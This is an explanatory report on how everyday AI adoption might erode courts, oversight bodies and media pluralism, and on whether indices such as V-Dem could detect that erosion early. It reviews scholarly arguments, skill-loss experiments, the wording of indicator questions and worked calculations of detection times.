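# Measuring whether AI is weakening courts, oversight bodies and pluralism before the damage shows

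## What would it mean for AI to weaken an institution, and why look for early signs?

Courts, audit offices, regulators, legislatures and newsrooms are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for everyday work such as sorting applications, summarising evidence and drafting letters. This often makes the work faster, and sometimes better. Some legal scholars and AI researchers argue that it can also weaken these bodies over the years, by eroding the skill, independence and openness to challenge that make official decisions worth trusting, even while the decisions keep coming out on time. Critics reply that these scholars and researchers overstate what AI does, or forget how badly many institutions worked before it arrived.

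Part of this dispute is about facts, so measurement should help. Several organisations already publish governance indicators, which regularly score some quality of a country's institutions. Two of the best known are the democracy indices of V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that surveys country specialists, and the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine ratings from many other organisations. It is far from clear that such scores could detect a slow loss inside a court or an audit office early enough for anyone to act, and the answer depends on what the loss would consist of.

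### The terms

Institutional health is how well an institution can still do its job independently, give reasons, correct its errors and be held to account. For example, a tribunal that hears appeals against parking fines is healthy if it can rule against the council that issued the fine, tells losing drivers why they lost, reopens a case when it turns out that a tree hid the road sign, and answers to a higher court.

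Now suppose that ten years later the tribunal works under the same statute and closes the same number of cases a month, but its adjudicators have come to routinely paste the council's summary into their rulings. This is institutional erosion, a gradual loss of institutional health that can occur while formal rules and visible output stay the same. The rules in practice now differ from the rules on paper, because drivers who attend no longer get the independent hearing they are still entitled to under the statute.

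An oversight body is an institution whose job is to check others, such as an auditor, ombudsman, inspector general, regulator or legislative committee. For example, a city auditor might visit a road to see whether the contractor really resurfaced it. Pluralism is the presence of many independent voices and sources of information in public life. A town with two newspapers and a radio station has some pluralism if each outlet sends its own reporter to council meetings. It has less if all three reprint the council's press release, because their coverage then comes from a single source.

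A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is meant to warn of, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. For the parking tribunal, the share of rulings that repeat the council's wording might be a leading indicator, while a newspaper exposé about thousands of wrongful fines would be a lagging one.

### Three places where ordinary use could do damage

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable account of how AI use can erode institutions. It borrows an old idea from political science and treats an institution as a system that processes information in three stages. At the input stage, people send in demands and facts by voting, filing appeals, suing or commenting on proposed rules. At the processing stage, officials weigh these under set procedures. At the feedback stage, decisions go back to the public,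 who can understand them, contest them and adjust what they ask for next. In a healthy institution the stages are coupled, meaning that public input affects what officials decide and their decisions are clear enough for people to challenge.

Their analysis assumes that AI does what its operators want, but not that machines have taken over most jobs. Harm comes from many individually acceptable uses added together.

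The input stage depends on submissions taking effort to write. An appeal takes an evening, and that effort has kept the volume near what human staff can read. The balance was fragile even before generative AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many public-records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from election work to retrieving documents. AI lets one person produce thousands of distinct, plausible submissions with almost no effort, and many agencies have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. An agency can filter submissions, but a filter strict enough to keep the volume manageable will also reject real citizens. It can also require longer forms or charge for priority, but that favours people with time, money or a lawyer.

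At the processing stage, the worry is that nobody can reconstruct how a decision was made. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues name three obstacles that compound each other. A model can explain its output, but there is no reliable way to confirm that the explanation matches what produced the output. There are too many decisions to review case by case. And trade secrecy, privacy law or a contract may keep auditors from examining the system at all. Human officials can be opaque too, as the paper concedes, but a court can put them under oath.

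Feedback fails because the inputs and processing have failed. If synthetic material has overwhelmed the inputs and no one can retrace how the agency processed them, a decision carries little information about what people asked for or where the agency went wrong.

A benefit appeal shows how the stages connect. Suppose a woman loses her disability payment after an automated review. She appeals, and so do many others, because claimants, advice firms and a few pranksters now draft appeals with AI. The agency cannot tell which letters come from people in need, so it introduces an online-only form and a system that ranks appeals by urgency. Her letter resembles a common template, so it drops down the queue. Arbel (2025), a law professor at the University of Alabama, expects courts to react similarly to AI-written filings. Litigants who can finally afford to bring a case may then face narrower rights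 and stricter procedures. He would prefer that courts use AI to handle more cases.

When an official opens her file, he finds an AI summary and a recommendation to refuse. He has forty more files to get through that afternoon, and he signs. She receives a fluent letter giving reasons, but neither she nor the official can know whether those reasons were the basis for the recommendation. She goes to a tribunal, which asks what information the system used and which rule it applied. The agency has kept only the letter, and the vendor claims trade secrecy. The tribunal may defer to the agency, or it may order a fresh decision, which will go through the same system. Even if she wins, the agency doesn't learn why it was wrong, and the next claimant with her condition gets the same refusal. She has had a right of appeal, written reasons and an independent tribunal throughout, and the agency's monthly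 report shows more appeals closed in fewer days.

The story is an illustration, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give examples only of single stages under strain, not of an agency where the whole chain has failed. The first stage may also reflect a benefit of AI. This woman may have been able to write an appeal only because of AI, and most of a jump in appeals may come from people who used to give up. Counting appeals is not enough to distinguish a flood from better access.

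AI can also weaken pluralism. If journalists, officials and voters consult the same few models, their opinions may agree because the models agree. Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem shows why independent judgment matters. If each of 101 people has a 60 percent chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all repeat one source that is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right 60 percent of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that models could also have the opposite effect, by flattering each user and hardening existing divisions. They do not claim to know which effect will be stronger, which makes it hard to choose a single measure to track.

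### "How AI Destroys Institutions" and the replies

Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the starkest case in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, arguing that AI degrades civic institutions when people use it as its makers intended.

In one sociological account, law is an institution and a particular court is an organisation that embodies it. An institution, on this account, consists largely of shared norms about how people do things, and it lasts only while people inside and outside believe in its purpose and competence. Staff pass on expertise to each other as they work. A hierarchy of roles ensures that somebody answers for each decision, and autonomy protects professional judgement from outside pressure.

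Hartzog and Silbey next consider "affordances", the uses that an object's design encourages, such as lifting a mug. They argue that AI systems encourage people to hand over tasks and defer to the result, and that three harms follow.

The first is to expertise, and it occurs whether the AI system is right or wrong. When the system is right, people practise less, managers value them less, and employees stop passing on what they know. When it is wrong, someone has to spend effort finding and fixing the error, or the error spreads.

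AI also changes how institutions make decisions. When software takes over a rule that staff once applied, discussed and sometimes bent, a moral choice moves from the official to the developer, and the places where someone might have objected disappear. Their example of such an objection is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile launch that proved to be a false alarm. They also ask the reader to imagine a demand for $100,000 in back taxes from a government that cannot explain how its system reached the figure but assumes that it is free of bias and arithmetical error. They consider the demand arbitrary even if the sum is correct, because the state has used force without giving a reason.

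The third harm is isolation. Colleagues who consult AI consult each other less, so they get less practice at disagreeing and lose their sense of common purpose. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of workers who had received sloppy AI-generated material from a colleague. About half came to see the sender as less capable, and 42 percent as less trustworthy.

Institutions in this condition stop adapting, and the public stops believing in them. The paper concludes that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

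Hartzog and Silbey's premise that AI "can only look backwards" and rarely produces original ideas is outdated, since AI systems were producing original research results by late 2026. This weakens their argument less than it might seem, because even a brilliant system that drafted every ruling would leave clerks without practice and the losing party without a human who could explain the outcome. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but thinks its argument applies to current generative systems, whereas Hartzog and Silbey also mean to include predictive scoring and automated content moderation.

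Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what baseline AI's effects should be judged against. Hartzog and Silbey compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to work, with transparent deliberation and a press that acts as a watchdog. Real courts and universities often fall well short of that. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, quotes Perlman's best example. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the realistic alternative to imperfect AI help is no help at all. That group is large, and Bibas, in an essay for the *Yale Law Journal* Forum, cites surveys in which nearly thirty percent of Americans' legal needs go unmet.

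Perlman recommends "calibration", which means looking at actual institutions and their failings and sorting the uses of AI one by one. Horwitz sees the disagreement as between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and a precautionary approach, which makes sense if the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible. He also suspects that AI is speeding up a decline with older causes. Newsrooms and universities had been losing respect for roles and rules for years before chatbots.

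Perlman's question matters for measurement because a score taken after AI arrives means little without one taken before, and the earlier score has to describe the institution as it actually was. Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", but their argument gives no way to tell how much of any later weakness AI added. Their remedies are also in tension with their diagnosis. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, a podcast interview (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), discusses the case for using tools built for one institution instead of general-purpose AI. If a better tool can avoid the harm, the harm varies with design and use, and researchers can compare the places where it occurs with those where it does not.

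A more relaxed view is that societies will adapt to AI, as they did to print and the internet. History partly supports this. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) note that print eventually acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and that markets acquired deposit insurance and securities regulators. But they add that these checks worked unevenly, needed constant revision and came about only through sustained effort by people who had seen a problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI leaves societies years to adjust, where they used to have decades, but they give little evidence for this. Both replies imply that adaptation depends on somebody noticing problems in time, so the historical record is a reason to look for early signs.

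### Which steps could measurement settle?

The argument mixes claims of different kinds, and only some of them are open to test.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who rely on AI lose skill | Empirical | How well they handle the same kind of case without the system, before and after adoption |
| Officials stop judging for themselves | Empirical | The override rate (the share of AI recommendations that the responsible human rejects or changes), read together with how often the system is wrong |
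| Nobody can reconstruct a decision | Empirical | Whether an outsider can rebuild a sample of decisions from the records |
| Colleagues consult each other less | Empirical | Logs or surveys of consultation and dissent |
| A machine's decision is illegitimate even when correct | Moral | Argument; a survey shows only what people accept |
| AI will destroy civic institutions | Forecast | Nothing yet, since the forecast has no date, baseline or threshold |

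Researchers have tested the first row most, though rarely on officials. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students free use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48 percent better than the control group in practice but 17 percent worse in an exam without GPT-4. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first twelve problems and could get a solution by typing "answer?". Once the assistant was gone, that group solved fewer problems and gave up sooner than people who had worked alone throughout.

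The evidence closest to professional work comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopy. The doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4 percent of examinations done without AI in the three months afterwards. The fall is large for so short a time, but the study had no randomised control group, and a change in the mix of patients or the season could account for some of it.

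Other results show little or no loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) lists an experiment that found immediate benefits from AI and no later loss of skill. It also notes that in the school trial, a tutor designed to guide students rather than give them answers removed most of the harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a board game with AI help did about as well as the others once the help stopped. Those who reasoned aloud to the assistant on at least 40 percent of their turns did clearly better.

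Skills decline in some settings but not in others, and how people use the AI system seems to matter a lot. This is evidence against calling the decline inevitable. The experiments also offer little support for claims about judges or auditors, who have years of training and would lose their skills over years, while most of the experiments tested students or volunteers over much shorter periods.

### Why results may be a late guide

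An institution's own statistics are a poor place to look for signs that AI is weakening it. An essay in Social Europe argues that ministries and regulators count almost nothing about themselves except output, such as cases closed, response times and service levels, and output is what AI most reliably sustains. In a British government trial, an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants around 26 minutes each a day. If fewer people can now produce the same output, the essay argues, budget holders will cut posts, starting with the junior ones where people learn judgement, because AI matches junior work most easily. Some years later, the office would still be able to produce briefings, but only with the AI system, and few people would remain who could notice when the system was confidently wrong.

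*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls much the same thing "capability debt", meaning that output is kept up at the expense of skill, review capacity and apprenticeship. Its evidence comes mainly from software development and is extended to other professions by analogy.

An office's decisions can stay accurate while its human reviewers get worse at catching AI errors. To use invented figures, suppose an AI system errs in 2 percent of cases and reviewers catch 80 percent of those errors, leaving 0.4 percent of decisions wrong. If the reviewers' skill declines until they catch only 40 percent, 1.2 percent of decisions are wrong. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.6 to 98.8 percent, even though reviewers catch half the share of errors they used to. If the vendor meanwhile improves the system so that it errs in 0.67 percent of cases, overall accuracy stays at 99.6 percent, and the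 decline in review doesn't show up in the accuracy figures.

This loss of skill becomes a problem when the system offers no help, as in an outage, a dispute with the vendor, a situation unlike anything in its records, or an appeal against the system itself. Otherwise, an office that gets as many decisions right as before serves the public equally well. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes the related point that a tool can be fair in its current outputs and still make future challenges harder, because fewer people have had practice in objecting and giving reasons.

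Experiments support the narrower claim that people's results with AI are a poor guide to their skill without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI on request. Predictions based on performance during the AI period were too high for people who had asked for help. In the board-game study, people who did best with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of about −0.31 among 97 people). Weaker players may simply have relied on the AI more, but the assisted score is misleading even so. Players' own ratings were also a poor guide, because those who had used AI rated their success in the unassisted round higher than the others did but did not reliably do better.

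Some evidence from inside government points the other way. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) studied two Brazilian government units that adopted AI with a structured method. One was an internal control office, an oversight body that had been working at the limit of its capacity. In August 2023 it handled a peak of 69 adjudications only with an emergency task force that worked on days off, and it risked losing cases to the statute of limitations. After adopting AI, it cleared its backlog and issued 664 percent more advisory notices, which are preventive work. An oversight body with time for prevention is healthier than an overwhelmed one, so this case does not fit the sweeping version of the erosion thesis. However, the figures measure only documents and time. They do not show whether the staff would do as well without the system, or whether their findings have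 become more or less independent.

The 2008 financial crisis is a precedent for trouble building up outside the numbers people watch. Farrell and colleagues recall that central banks had tracked the economy through only a few key variables. These looked stable while risk built up in the housing market, to which the banks paid little attention.

As a remedy, the Social Europe essay proposes periodically testing what staff can do without the system and recording the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance, which it calls a "dependency index". Almost no institution collects this number. Airlines do something close to this when they keep pilots in practice at flying by hand.

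### Why lost influence may be hard to regain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that some of the damage would be hard to repair, so a late warning may not be enough.

They argue that governments respond to citizens because of elections and, more fundamentally, because a state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices, serve in its army and obey most laws without force. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they credit this need with much of the growth of responsive government, since rulers who wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to offer schooling and political rights. Human staff can also restrain a government, because a police officer or a clerk can refuse an order.

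AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce much of a country's wealth, the state can tax the systems' owners and has less reason to invest in its people. If machines do much of the policing and administration, fewer people are in a position to refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income from oil or similar sources.

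Public services might improve while institutions weaken. The paper describes a state with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient administration, where elections continue but matter less and less. Such a country could get better scores for corruption and government effectiveness.

Recovery is hard, on this view, because people have lost the means to achieve it. Citizens have won rights back before by withholding taxes, labour or obedience that the state needed. If the state no longer needs these, a strike or a tax revolt poses little threat, and the government loses less by withdrawing rights.

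The argument assumes far more automation than the earlier appeal office example, and it is a forecast based on an analogy that has exceptions. Norway, for example, draws large revenues from oil but has remained a responsive democracy, and its strong institutions were in place before the oil. This suggests that the order of events matters, and that the time to check courts and auditors is while the state still depends on the people they protect.

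## What do existing governance indicators ask about?

Anyone checking on courts and auditors now would probably start with published scores. Some go back decades, so they describe institutions before AI. Four sets of scores dominate, and most of their questions were written before software could draft a court judgment.

### Who makes the main scores

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is the most detailed source of governance indicators. An international team of academics releases a new edition every year. The current edition, version 16, has 531 indicators and 251 indices built from them, according to V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026). V-Dem's staff look up plain facts, such as how many chambers a parliament has. For most other matters, V-Dem asks specialists on a country to choose among fixed answers to set questions, a method called expert coding. To explain why, V-Dem points out that it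 is easy to see whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but harder to judge how far it does so. A statistical procedure called a measurement model then combines several experts' answers into one score with a margin of uncertainty.

*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 country experts have contributed and that the data cover 182 countries from 1900 to 2025. V-Dem distinguishes seven principles of democracy and publishes full indices for five of them: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian. Courts and oversight bodies matter most to the liberal principle, which V-Dem defines as protecting individuals and minorities from the state and a tyrannical majority through civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on executive power.

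Freedom House, a non-profit based in Washington, has published *Freedom in the World* since the early 1970s. Each year, its analysts write a report on each country and propose a score from 0 to 4 on each of 25 questions, for a maximum total of 100. Advisers and staff then review the scores. The questions are broad, such as whether there is an independent judiciary and whether the media are free and independent, and the analysts work from a longer list of sub-questions under each.

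The World Bank compiles its Worldwide Governance Indicators from other organisations' data and has no questionnaire of its own. Every year it combines ratings from surveys of households and firms, commercial risk analysts, campaign groups and public bodies into six scores: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law, and control of corruption. For most of the indicators' history, the Bank rescaled each year's scores to a world average of zero, so a decline shared equally by every country would have left them unchanged. This matters for measuring AI's effects because AI is reaching many countries' institutions at about the same time.

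The World Justice Project publishes its *Rule of Law Index* yearly for more than 140 countries. It sends questionnaires to lawyers and other specialists and surveys ordinary households, including about their own dealings with courts and officials. Of the four, it comes closest to capturing the experience of someone like the woman who lost her disability payment. The index's headings include independent auditing of government, due process in administrative proceedings, and civil justice without unreasonable delay.

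These sources overlap more than their separate names suggest. Tufis and Hudson (2026), in *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook*, describe another well-known set of scores, which the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA publishes for 174 countries. It uses 155 indicators from other data sets, among them V-Dem and the 2026 edition of *Freedom in the World*. The World Bank has also drawn on both. When several indices agree that a country's courts are fine, they may be repeating the same experts, and a gap in V-Dem's questions can carry over into scores published under other names. (For European countries there are more specialised tools, such as the EU Justice Scoreboard and the Media Pluralism Monitor.)

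### Five V-Dem questions, with nobody applying pressure

V-Dem is the easiest of the four to audit because it publishes the exact wording of every question. The wording here comes from *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025). V-Dem lists the same court and oversight items as components of its 2026 indices.

Suppose AI now drafts a country's court rulings, sorts complaints to its ombudsman and writes much of its news, but no minister has threatened a judge or pressured an editor. Would an honest, well-informed expert answer V-Dem's questions any differently than before AI took on this work?

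| V-Dem indicator | What V-Dem asks experts | AI effect it could register | AI effect it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High court independence | How often the court, in cases that matter to the government, merely follows the government's wishes | A drafting tool that tilts rulings towards the government | Judges signing drafts they have not thought through, with no tilt either way |
| Compliance with the high court, and with other courts | How often the government obeys important rulings it disagrees with | Officials who fail to carry out a ruling because their automated system cannot apply it | Rulings that are thinly reasoned, or that seldom trouble the government |
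| Executive oversight | How likely a body such as an ombudsman or comptroller general is to investigate official wrongdoing and report against it | Complaint sorting that buries serious cases, if experts learn of it | Staff who still produce critical reports but could not do so without the system |
| Legislature investigates in practice | How likely a legislative body is to do the same | A committee too swamped with synthetic submissions to finish an inquiry | A critical report, written by AI, that no member of the committee could defend |
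| Print and broadcast media perspectives | Whether the major outlets represent a wide range of political perspectives | AI-written news that drops one important perspective from every major outlet | Outlets with different slants that all rewrite the same reporting |

To measure high court independence, V-Dem asks how often the court "makes decisions that merely reflect government wishes regardless of its sincere view", with answers from "always" to "never". The wording matters because, according to a note on the item, a court can side with the government and still be independent if the government's case persuaded it. A court lacks independence in this sense when it adopts the government's position and its own evaluation of the record makes no difference to the outcome.

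A judge who signs an AI draft after a glance fits the first part of the question very well, because her own view of the record hardly affected the decision. But the draft was not written to please the government, so the second part does not apply and the expert should answer "never". The court then gets the highest possible score for independence in a year when its judges may have stopped deciding cases themselves.

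Coppedge and colleagues also limit which courts and cases experts consider. The two independence items, one for the high court and one for lower courts, cover only cases that are salient to the government. Experts are asked to leave out specialised courts outside the judiciary, such as an immigration court within the executive branch, and to consider only federal courts in a federal country. These limits make sense for a survey about checks on national power, but they exclude many of the places with the heaviest caseloads, where the temptation to hand work to AI is presumably strongest. For example, a parking tribunal would rarely qualify, and most appeals over a single disability payment would not.

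Scores on the compliance items could improve because a court has become less of a check on the government. The items count only rulings that the government dislikes, and a court whose drafts shift towards safe, conventional results gives the government fewer occasions to disobey.

The two oversight items are more promising. V-Dem asks experts to imagine that executive officials have done something unconstitutional, illegal or unethical, and to estimate the chance of an investigation that ends in an unfavourable decision or report. The estimate should reflect anything that makes an investigation less likely, so it should fall if an ombudsman's new sorting system pushes the most serious complaints to the bottom of the pile.

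Experts can only score what they know about. If nobody opens an inquiry, there is no report to read, and few country specialists will have seen how an ombudsman's software ranks incoming post. The items also cover nothing beyond the unfavourable report. The Brazilian control office that cleared its backlog with AI would probably score higher than before, perhaps deservedly, but its score would be the same whether or not its staff could still do the work themselves.

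V-Dem's question about media perspectives gives the top score to a country where every perspective important in the society appears in at least one major outlet. Experts judge print and broadcast media as a whole, so individual outlets can be narrow without lowering the score. Suppose that five national newspapers, which together cover every important perspective, each use a language model to rewrite the same news agency report in their own style and with their own opinions. The country would still get the top score, although only one reporter gathered the facts.

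This item could, however, register one kind of AI effect even if no one had done anything wrong. The second-best answer applies when the media "systematically ignore at least one political perspective" that matters in the society. That description would fit, even without censorship, if a widely used model tended to leave out a regional party's view of a tax dispute and editors everywhere failed to add it. This is the only one of the five items whose question doesn't involve the government's conduct.

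### Erosion with an author

Most of these items are based on the assumption that erosion starts when someone, usually a government, acts against a check, which then either holds or gives way.

The courts chapter of V-Dem's codebook contains eleven questions for experts, not counting the one that asks for the high court's name. Eight concern what political authorities do to courts or whether courts defer to them: changes to the judiciary's formal powers, purges, verbal attacks, court packing, two items on independence and two on compliance. The other three cover bribery, the discipline of judges for misconduct, and whether any court may strike down unconstitutional policies. None covers whether judges write or understand the reasons they give for their rulings, or how well courts correct their mistakes.

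The chapter on the media is more mixed. Five of its ten items are about someone censoring, harassing or paying off journalists, or about journalists censoring themselves on subjects the government considers sensitive.

*When Do Courts Resist?*, an essay on judicial resilience, makes the related argument that V-Dem's court indicators capture what executives do against courts and neglect how courts respond. The essay is about courts that fight back, which is a different problem, and it overstates the case a little, since the independence items do concern how judges decide. But even those items compare judges' decisions with what the government wants, so they don't capture a court that has lost its independence to a vendor or to habit.

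Other governance indicators do the same as V-Dem. The World Bank's definition of government effectiveness includes the civil service's independence from political pressure, and the World Justice Project puts the independence of civil courts under the heading of freedom from "improper government influence".

Governments that packed courts and closed newspapers have done much of the damage these indices exist to record, so it is reasonable to assume that an identifiable actor is responsible. That actor may also use AI. If a justice ministry chose the drafting system for every court in the country and set its defaults, rulings might begin to lean the ministry's way, and V-Dem's experts could lower their judicial independence ratings as usual once the pattern became visible. The gap is the case Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, where many individually acceptable uses add up to harm.

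One V-Dem item on courts might pick up a consequence of that kind of harm. Each year, V-Dem asks experts whether changes to the judiciary's formal powers affected its ability to control arbitrary state power, and such changes include rules that make it harder to reach a court. If judges responded to a flood of AI-written filings with higher fees or stricter procedures, as Arbel expects, an expert could record the new rule. The item would not cover the flood itself or an informal habit of skimming the filings.

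### Would broader questions catch it anyway?

A defender of the indices could argue that they don't need a question about AI. V-Dem's survey also includes very general questions, about whether officials are impartial, whether people can get redress and whether public debate is reasoned. If AI made these things worse, the answers should get worse too, even if the questions don't identify the cause.

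The objection is partly right, and the best case for it is access to justice, which V-Dem scores separately for men and women. Experts judge whether trials are fair and whether people have an effective way to seek redress when public authorities violate their rights, including the right to appeal. A claimant who can appeal but can no longer find out why she lost has less effective redress than before. If many claimants were in her position, an expert could reasonably lower a country's rating from "almost always observed" to "usually observed".

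But AI also improves access by helping people bring cases they would otherwise have abandoned. An expert has to reflect both effects in a single answer, so the score might stay the same even if more people brought cases and fewer got a real hearing.

The indicator for impartial administration is harder to rely on. Coppedge and colleagues ask whether public officials are "rigorous and impartial", which they define as abiding by the law and treating like cases alike. The question covers the right officials, those who handle ordinary people's cases. But the available answers describe how far officials respect the law and how much arbitrary or biased administration there is, not how carefully officials examine a case.

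Suppose two claimants with the same illness used to get different results from a benefits office depending on who opened the file. A new system refuses them both because it misreads a medical term in their files. The office has become more impartial, since it now treats like cases alike. If the old differences came from favouritism, that is a real gain and the score should reflect it. An expert who knew about the misreading could say the office was failing to respect the law, but one who didn't could rate a consistent error above an inconsistent mix of right and wrong decisions. None of the scale's answer options covers whether an office can find its own errors.

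A similar problem affects the item on transparent laws and predictable enforcement, because software is predictable. An expert's rating depends largely on how they understand "arbitrary", a word that recurs in the answer options, and V-Dem's wording allows two readings. Hartzog and Silbey would call a correct tax demand arbitrary if nobody could explain it. An expert who takes the word to mean "erratic" would not apply it to a system that uses the same hidden formula for everybody.

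The items on public debate may be the most likely to produce misleading scores. For reasoned justification, V-Dem asks experts how far political elites defend their positions on important policy changes in public. In the codebook's example, a politician who wants to cut spending gets the lowest score for merely saying that it must be cut, and the highest for adding that taxpayers cannot afford current programmes, that higher taxes would hurt growth and that borrowing would cause inflation. A language model can turn the first speech into the second in a few seconds. If politicians' staff used one routinely, a country's score could rise without any politician having thought harder about spending. The item also leaves out the reasons that a tribunal or a benefits office gives, because experts are told to base their answer on prominent national leaders.

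Another item, called engaged society, covers how wide and how independent public deliberation is. The highest answer describes many groups and ordinary people discussing major policies among themselves. Thousands of synthetic comments on a proposed rule look much like this from a distance. An alert expert might object that these comments are not independent, but the lower answers describe debate that elites suppress, control or confine to a few specialised groups, and none describes debate in which some participants do not exist.

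The broad items could register the harm, but mostly after someone else had found it. Once a court ruling or newspaper investigation revealed that an agency had wrongly refused thousands of people, experts would have good reason to lower their scores for impartiality and access to justice. Until then, they would see faster decisions, more uniform treatment and better-written reasons, all of which raise these scores. The broad items may therefore be misleading in the years before the harm is exposed.

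The other indices have similar strengths and weaknesses. Freedom House asks whether government operates with openness and transparency, and an analyst could lower that score if an agency refused to disclose its decision system, citing a vendor's trade secrets. The World Justice Project's household surveys might show that people felt nobody had listened to them, but its scores for delay would improve because the agency closed cases sooner.

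### Indices that already mention AI

A few instruments cover digital technology directly. One is V-Dem's Digital Society Survey, which has a separate codebook, *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026). The version of the survey that V-Dem published in 2025 had 37 items on topics such as online disinformation, internet shutdowns, government monitoring of social media and hate speech by political parties, but no item's title mentions AI.

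Experts could still count some of AI's effects. Several items concern false information spread by governments, parties or foreign states, and a fake video counts whether an editor or a model made it. But these items, too, require someone to be responsible, and a change that nobody directs can be misread. V-Dem's polarisation items include one on whether the major online outlets present political news in a similar way, with answers running from opposing presentations at the bottom to similar ones at the top. If every outlet came to rely on the same model for its copy, the country would appear less polarised, and the loss of pluralism would look like an improvement.

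Freedom House goes further in *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly assessment of internet freedom in about 70 countries. The 2023 edition, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson), found that people in at least 16 countries had used generative AI to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence public debate. In at least 21 countries, laws required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech. These counts are useful, but they cover only manipulation and censorship. The questionnaire also covers the diversity and reliability of online information, so an analyst could record a decline in either even if nobody was to blame for it. It does not cover how a court or an audit office uses AI in its own work.

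In the *AI and Democratic Values Index*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, grades countries on their AI policies. Its researchers check, for example, whether a government has endorsed the OECD's AI principles, whether the public can take part in making AI policy, whether an independent agency oversees AI, and whether people have a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions.

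Such commitments may well protect institutions, and a country without them is probably at greater risk. But they are only written rules. The woman with the disability claim could live in a country with an excellent CAIDP score, including credit for a statutory right to an explanation, and still receive a fluent letter that neither she nor the official who signed it can check.

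## How small or slow a decline can a democracy index detect?

Even if experts notice that a country's courts and oversight bodies are getting slightly worse each year and lower their ratings to match, the country's published score still has to fall far enough to stand out from its margin of error. V-Dem publishes that margin, so we can estimate how long this would take. The United States is a convenient first example because its score fell sharply in 2025.

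### The US score in 2025

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of a country's elections with its liberal protections (courts, legislative checks and civil liberties). In a statement on its 2026 data, V-Dem put the US score at 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025. This was by far the largest one-year fall in the US score since 1789, and about three times the next largest in any country that year. Only 36 of 25,464 yearly country scores show a bigger drop. The biggest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

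These figures are best estimates. Each comes with a credible interval, the range in which the true value lies with a stated probability, according to the measurement model. For the US in 2025, V-Dem's 68 percent interval runs from 0.51 to 0.62. Coppedge and colleagues equate such an interval with one standard deviation on either side of the estimate, so the standard deviation here is about 0.055. A fall of 0.18 is large compared with that, but a fall of 0.01 is small.

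### How long a slow decline takes to show

The following calculation is an illustration, not a V-Dem result. It assumes that a country's true score falls by 0.01 a year, that experts' ratings reflect the decline as it happens, and that each yearly score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.055. An analyst compares the first year's score with a later one and tests whether the change is statistically significant at the 95 percent level.

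If the errors in the two years' scores are independent, the change between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.055 × √2, or about 0.078. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the change must exceed 1.96 times that, or about 0.15. A decline of 0.01 a year takes about 16 years to exceed this threshold.

Assuming that errors in different years are independent is probably too pessimistic. Many of the same experts rate a country year after year, and someone who was a little generous about 2024 is likely to be so about 2025 too, so part of the error cancels out when the two scores are compared. As Coppedge and colleagues describe, the measurement model also treats a run of years in which no expert changed a rating as a single year, so those years share the same error. If errors in any two years correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of the change drops to 0.055 × √0.4, or about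 0.035. The change then has to reach only about 0.07 to be detected, which takes seven years.

| Errors in different years | Change needed | Years to reach it | Years for an 80% chance of detection | Years if the analyst fits a trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.15 | 16 | 22 | 11 |
| Correlated at 0.8 | 0.07 | 7 | 10 | 6 |

The fourth column is included because error will push the estimated change below the threshold about half the time when the true decline is just at the threshold. The last column shows what an analyst gains by using every yearly score instead of only two.

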